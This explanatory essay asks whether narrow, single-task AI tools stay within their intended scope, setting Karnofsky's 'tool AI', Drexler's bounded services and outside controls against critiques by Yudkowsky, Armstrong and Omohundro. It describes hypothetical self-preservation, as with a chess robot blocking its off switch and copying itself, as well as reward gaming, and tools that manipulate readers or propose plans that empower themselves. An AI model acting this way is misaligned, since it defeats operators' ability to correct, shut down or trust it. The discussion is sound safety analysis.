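# Narrow AI tools and general AI systems: do single-task algorithms stay within their assigned scope?

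## What a narrow AI system is, and what counts as leaving its scope

A narrow AI system is one that developers trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, and that needs retraining before it can do others. Examples include programs that play chess, rank search results or identify animal species in photographs. A general AI system can do a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody explicitly trained it for. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The difference matters because many proposals for safe AI rely on narrow systems, on the reasoning that people can test, understand and switch off a system that does one thing. Critics reply that systems that learn from data pick up abilities and methods nobody assigned, and that people keep finding new uses for existing tools.

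The dispute is about a system's scope, meaning the task, inputs, methods and uses that its designers or operators intended. Three systems illustrate the idea: a chess engine, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and a language model that a shop uses to answer its customers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the first two kinds as superhuman at a single task, giving as examples Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's own AlphaFold. Shops rarely build such a language model themselves and instead build a chatbot on another company's general system, an arrangement that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as a typical example of deployment.

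### How training gives a system its task

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas nearly all current AI systems use a neural network, a mathematical structure with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts those weights to improve a score, called the training objective. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses image recognition as an example. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the correct label. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the correct label gets a higher probability next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can label pictures that were not in the training set. A protein predictor learns in much the same way, from structures that laboratories have measured.

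Chess engines often learn by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good outcomes and penalise it for bad ones instead of giving it correct answers. The engine plays many games, often against copies of itself, and is rewarded for winning. The developers specify the result they want but not how the engine should achieve it.

The training distribution is the range of examples or situations in training. Developers usually check a narrow system on a holdout set, meaning examples of the same kind that they kept back from training. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this suits single-task systems because the task determines the inputs and the correct answers, so testers can cover the expected inputs and others can repeat the measurement. But a holdout set comes from the same source as the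 training data, so it gives little information about how the system will perform under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes four kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs become unfamiliar while the task stays the same, as when a biologist gives the predictor an engineered protein that resembles nothing in nature. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when most of the shop's customers need refunds after a product recall. In concept drift, the right answer to the same question changes, as when the shop shortens its return period. In adversarial shift, somebody designs inputs to cause errors, such as a message written to trick the assistant into granting a discount.

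A system can handle some aspects of a change from its training conditions but not others. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network that had learned chess purely by imitating existing play. The network kept making legal moves even in positions far from anything in its training. It was also tested on Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, and on Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns instead of the usual pieces. In these variants, it adapted its strategy only partly and played worse than engines that search through possible continuations. Against players on the website Lichess, however, it played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess.

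The training data cannot settle whether Chess960 was within that network's scope, because scope depends on what people intended the network to do. Intended uses often differ from the training data. For example, biologists want a protein predictor precisely for proteins unlike those whose structures they already know.

Developers train general systems in stages. Pre-training on a vast and varied body of text, images or audio produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, usually specialised, set of examples, such as the collection of radiological images mentioned in the *International AI Safety Report*. A model fine-tuned on scans may only ever be used to read scans, which makes it look like a narrow system. Wang and colleagues still class it as general, because fine-tuning modifies an existing model and leaves in place the broad internal representation on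 which its other abilities depend. By contrast, developers usually rebuild a single-task system from scratch to give it a new task.

### Why next-word prediction yields a general system

Language models look like an exception to the rule that one training task makes a narrow system. In pre-training they only predict the next token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, its penalty is −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. It depends only on that probability, and the formula has no separate term for skill at translation, arithmetic or law.

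A language model's generality comes from its training text. When a French sentence precedes its English version, the model predicts the English better if it can translate. Likewise, it predicts the rest of a worked sum better if it can add, and the rest of a computer program better if it can program. Aguirre therefore thinks it is misleading to call language models narrow just because they predict words, since their training data contains the outputs of many tasks, and predicting those outputs well requires doing the tasks. Later reinforcement learning broadens the model's abilities further, because people reward it for many kinds of useful answers. Wang and colleagues give a related account of models trained to fill in missing words. To do this for arbitrary sentences, a network builds an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it on. They take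 no position on whether this representation amounts to a grasp of meaning.

The chess network that learned by imitation is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it too learned by predicting what comes next, in its case a move. But its data held only chess, and it plays only chess. How much of the world the training examples cover is therefore a better test of narrowness than the number of training tasks.

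### Competing definitions of "narrow"

Aguirre, a physicist who argues for building controllable tools instead of autonomous general systems, defines narrow AI as a system that developers deliberately train for a particular task or small set of tasks, that needs retraining for new ones, and that has a small range of capability. He considers this equivalent to saying that narrow AI has a predictable scope and predictable behaviour, though its results may be surprising. For example, a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee, but it generally does nothing except play chess.

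These two formulations are not equivalent. If "narrow" means "predictable in scope", no narrow system can ever leave its scope, because a system that did would no longer count as narrow. The safety claim is then true by definition, whatever real chess engines or protein predictors do. The formulation in terms of training is better to work with because it leaves the question open to evidence.

Kriuk, in a monograph from May 2026, proposes a different test, based on who does the adapting when circumstances change. A system is narrow relative to a setting if, whenever a change in that setting requires different behaviour, a human has to change the system from outside. Retraining, fine-tuning and writing a new prompt (the text that instructs the model) all count as human intervention. Kriuk concludes that large language models are mostly narrow, however many subjects they cover. A program that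 solves only one class of equations but chooses its own settings would be less narrow.

Narrowness in this sense comes in degrees, and Kriuk offers an index of its opposite, adaptivity:

α = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × ρ

Here *h* is the number of settings a human must choose to set the system up for a typical task, *h*max is the number for a system hand-tuned to that task, and ρ is performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. A system that needs 5 settings when the hand-tuned system needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Kriuk concedes that the index is crude, and the monograph contains no experiments.

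By this test ChatGPT is narrow, whereas Aguirre treats it as the standard example of a general system. Kriuk's test is relevant to upkeep, since an assistant that nobody updates will go on quoting last year's return policy. But it seems badly suited to questions of scope, because it concerns changes in behaviour that circumstances require, and a system leaves its scope by doing things that nobody required. For example, a shop's assistant can depend on human prompting for everything it does and still give customers tax advice.

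Looking only at tasks still leaves borderline cases. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow, and so do Morris and colleagues. Their influential 2024 classification, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places AlphaFold under "Superhuman Narrow AI" with the chess engine Stockfish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other jobs, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. The disagreement is partly about versions of AlphaFold and partly about whether to judge a system by what its developers trained it to do or by what others can adapt it to do.

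### Four ways a system can be narrow

People call a system narrow because of its training, its abilities, the actions available to it, or its instructions. In a chess engine, all four have nearly the same scope, so calling it narrow causes little confusion.

| | Chess engine | Protein-structure predictor | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chess games | Protein sequences and measured structures | Text on almost every subject, then fine-tuning |
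| Abilities | Playing and assessing chess | Predicting structures, and some related tasks | Writing, translating, programming, advising and much else |
| Actions | Output a move | Output a structure | Reply to customers, look up orders, perhaps issue refunds |
| Instructions | None needed; the task is built in | None needed; the task is built in | Help the customers of one shop |

The customer-service assistant is narrow in its actions and instructions, but it is a general system under the definition based on training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. In the assistant's case, these other components limit its actions, and the limits on its job come mostly from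 a written instruction. The shop can change either set of limits in an afternoon without retraining the model, but such changes could not turn a chess engine into a protein predictor.

Limits on an AI system's actions can be loose or tight, and the boundary between the two is blurred. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software functions that AI models can call, separates narrow-purpose access, such as retrieving data from one platform, from general-purpose access, such as operating a web browser or a whole computer. A language model classified the servers that bundle these functions, and six human experts, who labelled 100 servers each, agreed with it 72% of the time. By the usual statistical measure, that is only fair agreement.

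### Breadth and autonomy

How many things a system can do is separate from how much it does without a person. A tool computes an answer, reports it, and leaves the action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions to achieve an objective. According to the online forum LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. Karnofsky proposed tools as an alternative to general AI agents, so the term has never implied a narrow system.

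In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since it drives without human control in the conditions it is built for but does nothing except drive. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without access to other software, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that the car is narrower than the chatbot and acts far more on its own.

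The same model can also move along the scale of autonomy without retraining. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes with the software and surroundings its operators give it. A chess engine is a tool when it suggests moves to someone studying a game, but it becomes an agent in a very limited environment when it is connected to a website where it plays its own games. The shop's assistant becomes more autonomous in a similar way, with more at stake, when the shop lets it issue refunds.

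*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents that people use the word "agent" in quite different ways. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which includes self-driving cars. Anthropic's definition refers to language models that direct their own processes, so it excludes a driving system built without one.

### Four ways of leaving scope

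A system's scope covers a task, a range of inputs, a set of methods and a set of uses, and the system can leave its scope in any of these respects.

A system may have abilities beyond its assigned task. The shop's assistant can write a sonnet or debug a program, even if no customer ever asks it to. Protein predictors have fewer extra abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models trained to predict protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact and to design cyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains of amino acids. An unused ability does no harm in itself, but it determines what could happen if a restriction fails. A customer who asks the assistant for medical advice is making an out-of-domain query, a request outside the assigned job, and the reply will show whether the restriction holds.

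A system's behaviour may also change when its inputs do. Often it simply fails, as when the predictor returns a wrong structure for an unfamiliar protein. In other cases, called goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Suppose the assistant learned from conversations in which the well-served customers were always the ones who got refunds. It might then go on giving refunds for fraudulent claims, and this is harder to spot than incompetence because its replies would still be fluent and polite.

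A system can use unintended methods or cause unintended effects even when its task and inputs are the expected ones. If the shop's developers reward the assistant for closing complaints quickly, it can earn the reward by closing them unsolved. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective by a method the designers did not want. Side effects need not improve the score. For example, a driving system can deliver its passenger safely and on time but block a bus lane in the process.

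Finally, people can use a system for something its makers did not intend. A player who consults a chess engine on a phone during a tournament does this, but the engine works as it always does, so testing it more thoroughly would not help. Many real cases are mixed. For example, a customer who gets the shop's assistant to write a school essay is putting it to a new use, through an ability the shop never needed, with an input the shop did not expect. Instructing the assistant to refuse such requests does not remove the ability, whereas a model that had never learned to write essays would not need the instruction.

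## The case that single-task tools stay controllable

People who trust narrow systems do not usually claim that these systems make no mistakes. They claim that operators can find the mistakes, correct them, and switch the system off whenever they like. At its strongest, the argument has four premises about a single-task system such as a chess engine:

1. It lacks the knowledge to model its operators, so it cannot anticipate or deceive them.
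2. It has no actions available that could affect them.
3. Testers can check its behaviour over most of the inputs it will meet.
4. Its operators can replace it without resistance.

These are the knowledge, action, testing and replacement premises. None of them limits skill, so a system can be far better than any human at its task and still satisfy all four.

The knowledge premise holds for a chess engine because nothing in its training concerned people, computers or power switches. A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* (2012) gave a more extreme example, an imaginary "Math Oracle" that receives some axioms and a statement, and has to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible. It can rewrite its own code and may become extremely intelligent. The commenter still judged it safe, because the little it knows would fit a great many different worlds, and because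 its operators restore it to its original state after every run. Another commenter replied that its ignorance also limits its usefulness. With some knowledge of physics it could solve engineering problems, but with enough knowledge of the earth and of humans it could become dangerous.

Some tasks require that knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which is nominally a narrow task but requires extensive knowledge of the real world to be done reliably and safely. Unlike a chess engine, which needs no information about people, a self-driving car would be useless without information about pedestrians.

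The action premise depends on what a system can output. A chess engine outputs a starting square and a destination, so it has at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible outputs, not counting the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. None of them does anything beyond the board. But the premise doesn't cover what people do with a system's answers. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter regulation even if it were narrow and passive. Its operator might control it completely and use it to design a pathogen.

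Testers cannot check even a chess program on every legal position, because there are more than 10^40 of them. They rely instead on the rules of the game, which fix the form of every input and determine who won. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, attributes this advantage to how developers build narrow systems. To have a working system at all, they must define the boundaries of the task, assemble the data and decide how to measure behaviour, and outsiders can in principle inspect each of those decisions. An organisation that adopts a general system can skip this work because the system already runs, so safety questions become optional. A narrow system that can be inspected may still go uninspected or fail inspection.

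The replacement premise covers resistance from the system itself and from the people who rely on it. A system that has no information about its operators and cannot affect them will not resist being switched off. But a hospital that has organised its work around a program for reading scans may find the program very hard to withdraw, however narrow it is.

A system would need both knowledge and suitable actions to resist deliberately, so either of the first two premises is enough to rule out deliberate resistance. Neither rules out ordinary errors, so the argument also needs testing. Most writers who defend AI tools rely on only some of the premises, and several are not defending narrow systems.

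### Computing an action and carrying it out

Karnofsky relied mainly on the action premise. He distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to build advanced AI agents with reliably good goals. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, which begins with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the one it chooses. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

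Tools and agents share the first step of this procedure. The program calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*:

*A*\* = argmax *P*(*A*, *D*), taken over all the actions *A* under consideration

In the second step, a tool reports *A*\*, together with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out *A*\*. Wherever the calculation is a separate step in the code, programmers can choose whether the program then reports *A*\* or carries it out. Karnofsky thought this was true of nearly all existing software, including the chess engine Rybka. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on television, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

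Neither step is an instruction to bring about a high value of *P* in the world. Karnofsky inferred that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that there was no reason to expect it to trick anyone. Some object that a program may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats *D* as fixed and, if more data would help, recommends collecting them and explains why. Once experience has shown that particular steps work as intended, its operators can let it take them without review.

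Karnofsky called the general system he proposed "tool-AGI". He cited the record of ordinary software as evidence that general intelligence could work this way too. He also had an intuition, though not a highly confident one, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out.

Today's general systems fit only part of this description. The software around a language model can show a proposed action to a person instead of executing it, but no programmer specified the *P* that leads the model to its proposal. Training shaped whatever plays the role of *P*, and it is stored in weights that people cannot read. Karnofsky's assurance about trickery depended on knowing what the program calculates, so it is much weaker for a language model than for Google Maps.

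Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tools pose many of the same problems as agents, and Armstrong identified one of these problems in how a tool reports its plans. Suppose somebody asks a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Its best plan would probably be a long series of commands, payments and emails whose purpose nobody could recognise, so people would have to judge the plan by the tool's own summary. The tool then needs a standard for good summaries, and Armstrong argued that a bad standard is as dangerous as a bad goal in an agent. For instance, if a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan that rewires their minds to make them agree would meet the standard. People also can't train the tool by choosing between summaries, because they don't know what the plans would really do. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only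 slightly safer than an agent. Some readers objected that he had assumed a far more powerful and less transparent system than Karnofsky had in mind.

Armstrong's objection is weak against most single-task tools. A driver can see on the map where a route goes. A chess player can play through the line that an engine recommends, and even if the purpose of a move remains unclear, it affects only the game. Karnofsky's proposal therefore seems to work better for the narrow programs he used as illustrations than for the general system he wanted to defend.

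### General ability from many bounded services

A large enough collection of bounded tools might do everything that people want from a general agent. Drexler (2019) developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* under the name "Comprehensive AI Services". Earlier studies had mostly pictured superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler looked instead at how people produce AI systems through research and development, and at how those systems provide services by performing tasks.

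Research and development consists of tasks, so some services can develop other services. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's later restatement, describes general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a drug. One service searches the literature, another proposes molecules, and another predicts which of them will bind to the target protein. If the laboratory has no way to predict toxicity, a development service trains a new system on toxicity data. Together, the services do much of what a general research agent would do, but only the laboratory's staff have the goal of finding a drug.

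Drexler's model allows for agents. The reference entry *Comprehensive AI services* quotes him describing them as "a class of service-providing products". People can order an agent when they need one, but progress does not require agents. In his model, self-improvement produces a series of new products that people can test before using them, whereas an agent that rewrites its own code might change faster than anyone could check.

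The model relies on the action and replacement premises. Each service performs a limited task and hands over the result, and the laboratory can exchange one toxicity predictor for another. But what is true of each service may not be true of all of them together. If one service handles the staff rota, another the budget and another the purchasing, the whole system holds a lot of information about its operators and can act on their behalf. Testing the services one at a time does not show how they interact. Fifty services form 1,225 possible pairs, and a service that develops other services keeps adding more.

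Many current services, like the shop's assistant, also differ from Drexler's bounded components because companies build them on a general model with far more knowledge than the task requires.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality, and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. In March 2025 he considered humans the only example of all three at a high level. He worries least about systems that are strong in just one, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality), or AlphaGo, which is extremely good at one game (intelligence). Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

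Aguirre calls most of what remains "Tool AI", a category much wider than narrow AI. It includes highly intelligent general systems that only answer questions, and general systems that are no better than humans, as long as people keep control of them. In one design he mentions, half of a computing budget goes to training a general model and the other half to making that model superhuman in a narrower range of tasks. The result would still be a general system by the definition based on training. So only some of his tools are safe because of what they do not know, and the safety of the others depends on low autonomy or modest ability.

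Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what a tool with some autonomy can do. By a guarantee he means a probability for a given failure and a reason to believe that number, such as engineers supply for other safety-critical equipment. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 such proofs were practical only for quite short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI proof software to make them practical for more complex ones. He says only that people may be able to manage powerful tools.

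Part of the uncertainty is that, according to Aguirre, pushing very hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training such systems to be deliberately weak at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. This problem seems less pressing for single-task systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so a system can sometimes become very good at one task without as much training as a general system.

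In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a highly general and highly intelligent system that would not act. One component would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include an explicit measure of uncertainty. Karnofsky's tool ranks actions by how well they serve a chosen end, whereas Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, and operators could use it to judge whether an AI agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm before the agent takes it.

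Scientist AI would have to know a great deal about people, so the knowledge premise does not hold for it at all. Its safety depends on whether developers can train a system that understands that much but has no goals of its own, a problem they don't have to solve to make a chess engine safe.

### Control from outside the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also regard AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which economists call general-purpose technologies because they have uses throughout the economy. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies the same view to everything that people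 call AI. If they are right, people can control an AI system even if it has more than one task.

They reason that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Auditors can assess the system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can detect unexpected behaviour and bring in a person when necessary. Operators can also apply the security principle of least privilege, giving each component only the access its work requires. Least privilege is a way to make the action premise true by design, while audits and monitoring help make up for the fact that tests can never cover every input. The argument does not rely on the knowledge premise.

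Narayanan and Kapoor argue against having a person approve every action, which is roughly what Karnofsky's tool mode involves. They say this usually removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

They use phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money, to explain why the controls should sit outside the model. A model that helps write an email cannot tell whether the sender is honest without a lot of information about the sender, and giving it that information would violate least privilege. They would rather rely on email filters, browser protections and security training for users. In their guide, they write that controlling AI without alignment, meaning without first giving it the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

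*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this for advanced AI. They value such controls while AI is close to human level, and they concede that the controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did not act as an agent, but they doubt that AI will stay that way. They point out that ordinary computer security assumes people know which parts of their own system they can trust. They give Gmail's spam filter, a narrow system, as an example of a part that can be trusted because it is certainly not plotting against anyone. The two sides therefore disagree about capable general agents, but neither gives a reason to think outside controls would fail for a spam filter.

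An operator who controls a tool can still misuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) notes that automated tools for finding security flaws in software have outperformed humans for years, and that anyone can download them for free. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what breaks it. Defenders adopted these tools too, and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems under test. The paper acknowledges that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Still, the fuzzers did what their users told them to do, and the danger came from users who meant harm.

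### Extending a chess engine

The four premises describe a chess engine that stays as its developers built it. But people keep adding features to software, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that competition favours turning tools into agents. A thought experiment shows which premises would fail if developers gave the engine a language interface, internet access or the ability to continue learning.

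A language interface can be harmless. If the engine's assessment of a position selects one of a few hundred prepared sentences, such as "White is losing a pawn", all four premises still hold. They no longer all hold if developers connect the engine to a general language model so that players can ask any question. The combined system contains the model's knowledge of people and can affect them, since a reply may persuade or mislead its reader. It is also far harder to test, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100 = 10^400 strings of 100 words, and there are no fixed rules for which replies are correct. The engine itself has learned nothing, so developers can restore a system that satisfies the premises by removing the language model.

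A chess engine with internet access still can't send an email or copy itself to another computer if its only outputs are chess moves and a program submits them to a single website. Karnofsky was willing to allow a data-collecting tool a similarly short list of safe, predetermined actions. The action premise fails once developers add outputs that can send arbitrary requests to arbitrary sites. Even then, an engine that knows only chess could not plan to deceive anybody, though it might do accidental damage, such as flooding a site with requests.

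Continued learning undermines the testing premise first, because each test result describes an earlier version of the engine. If the engine learns only from the moves in further games, its knowledge remains knowledge of chess, though it may come to include the weaknesses of regular opponents, which is already a very limited model of some people. What it learns also depends on the reward. If the developers reward the engine for keeping customers at the board instead of for winning, it could learn which kinds of game make a particular customer play on. Developers also lose more by replacing the engine, since a fresh copy lacks whatever the old one has learned. They can avoid most of these problems by saving tested versions and returning to them, much as the Math Oracle's operators reset it after every run.

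| Addition to the engine | Knowledge | Action | Testing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared sentences | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| General language model | Fails | Weakened | Fails | Holds |
| Moves sent to one website | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Unrestricted web requests | Holds | Fails | Weakened | Holds |
| Continued learning from games | Slightly weakened | Holds | Fails unless testers check each version | Weakened |

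The additions are more serious in combination. With unrestricted web requests alone, the engine can reach people but has no knowledge of them. A general language model would supply that knowledge, and continued learning would let the system adjust its behaviour to people's responses. None of the first three premises would then hold, and operators could no longer be sure of replacing the system without resistance. A company could still sell it as a chess tutor, and most customers might use it only for that.

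## The case that learning systems outgrow their assigned task

In the previous example, people made a chess engine harder to control by adding things to it. Many critics of AI tools think a system can go beyond its task without such additions. They make three arguments, which are easy to confuse but support different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Armstrong argue that a system can do harm just by reporting plans, so leaving the last step to a person would not make a planner safe. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to resist shutdown, so a harmless goal would not make it safe. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a system with an objective nobody chose, in which case developers may not know what the objective is.

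### Reports that affect their readers

In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky examined a short program Karnofsky had written to set out his tool procedure for a general version of Google Maps. Yudkowsky called four parts of it "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. These parts were understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan and explaining it.

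Finding a good plan is hard because even Google Maps cannot check every route. A programmer would use a search method that estimates the remaining distance and skips unpromising roads. The faster methods of this kind guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best one, so the answer depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the scoring rule. On a road map, these shortcuts may add a few minutes to the drive. Harder problems require more inventive searches. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. Yudkowsky inferred that a planner able to beat humanity's best solutions to such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs.

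Explaining the plan raises a different problem. If somebody asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences with a score at the end of each. Designers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand, but then the program needs a rule for choosing between explanations, much like Armstrong's standard for good summaries. One such rule is

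*m*\* = argmax E[*V* | the user reads *m*], taken over all possible messages *m*

where *V* is whatever the designers want more of and E is its expected value. Google Maps scores only the routes, whereas a program that follows this rule scores its messages by what happens after somebody reads them, so its reports are a means of influencing the reader.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that this answer will lead the patient to commit suicide. The suicide would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the answer true, so rewarding accurate predictions would not prevent this failure. Rewarding only good outcomes might favour a falsehood that leads people to do what the program scores as good. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool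 AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a question-answering system might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. Yudkowsky thought that telling a program only to make suggestions settles very little until somebody turns the instruction into mathematics, though he did not say that any particular failure was certain.

This objection seems right about systems that choose messages for their effect on people. However, Karnofsky's sketch used a fixed display much like Google Maps', so the objection applies to it only if no fixed display could make the plans understandable. That is plausible for a plan to reform an economy but not for a driving route. A program that labels scans learns from whether its labels are correct, and what the doctor does next has no effect on its score. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their replies come closer to Yudkowsky's case, because a reply can earn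 a good rating by pleasing the reader.

People can also use an answer safely without understanding it if they can test it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a planner that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can verify how the protein will fold. A laboratory could still make the protein and measure its shape, but nobody can try out a plan for an economy in the same way.

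### Plans that give the planner more power

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* concerns the content of a plan rather than its presentation. Suppose a company asks an AI planner how to double its exports with its current money, staff and influence. The best plan uses all of the company's resources well, including the planner. If the planner is far more capable than the staff, the best plan may be to turn the planner into an agent with the goal of doubling exports. Armstrong thought this would hold for almost any goal, and that such a plan would be better if the tool were smarter. The plan might not mention the change openly. It could involve copying the software into another design, or arranging things so that the company always followed the planner's advice.

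A planner told to do one finite thing and then stop can report a plan that makes it an agent, and then stop. A reader had objected that such a tool would not create agents, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Another objection was that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong said he could certainly construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan was to become an agent, but that the real question was how far the toy case generalises, and answering it would be a much longer project.

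The title is somewhat misleading, because the planner only has to rank the plan first and doesn't have to want anything. People can still turn the plan down if they recognise what it does. Two other conditions are harder to meet. The planner's options must include changes to the planner itself, and it must be able to predict what it would achieve with more power. A route planner such as Google Maps fails both conditions because its options are all sequences of roads. It couldn't propose being put in charge of the traffic lights, even though that might shorten a journey.

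### The chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro applied his argument directly to a system with a single task. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He illustrated the idea with a chess-playing robot in a March 2008 conference talk, later transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The example has four steps:

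1. The robot values futures in which it plays more good chess.
2. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess.
3. It therefore gives a very low value to actions that allow somebody to switch it off.
4. It takes the actions it values most, so it tries to prevent the shutdown.

Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off today. It can then expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If it can cut the risk to 1% by blocking the switch, and doing so takes the time it needs to win five games, the expected number rises to 0.99 × 995, or about 985. The robot would block the switch to win more games, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of its owner. Omohundro thought that similar reasoning would lead it to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing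 chess".

Omohundro supported the fourth step with a theorem from economics, which states that agents can lose resources for nothing if they do not act as if they were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. He expected self-improving systems to find and remove such weaknesses. This expectation assumes that a system can examine and change itself, which a chess engine cannot do.

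Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic but that very smart people still argued against it. One objection came from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University. Its post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, the game of chess, so the program cannot look for ways to win outside it, however much computing power it has. The post says it begs the question to reply that a program with a wider search space could do so. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and says people who teach it chess should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

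The objection holds for an ordinary chess engine. The engine predicts only the positions that can follow from a move, so it has no way to represent a shutdown or rate it as bad. The second step of Omohundro's example is true, but the engine cannot take it into account. Omohundro's robot is different because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal. That definition already assumes a search space wider than chess positions.

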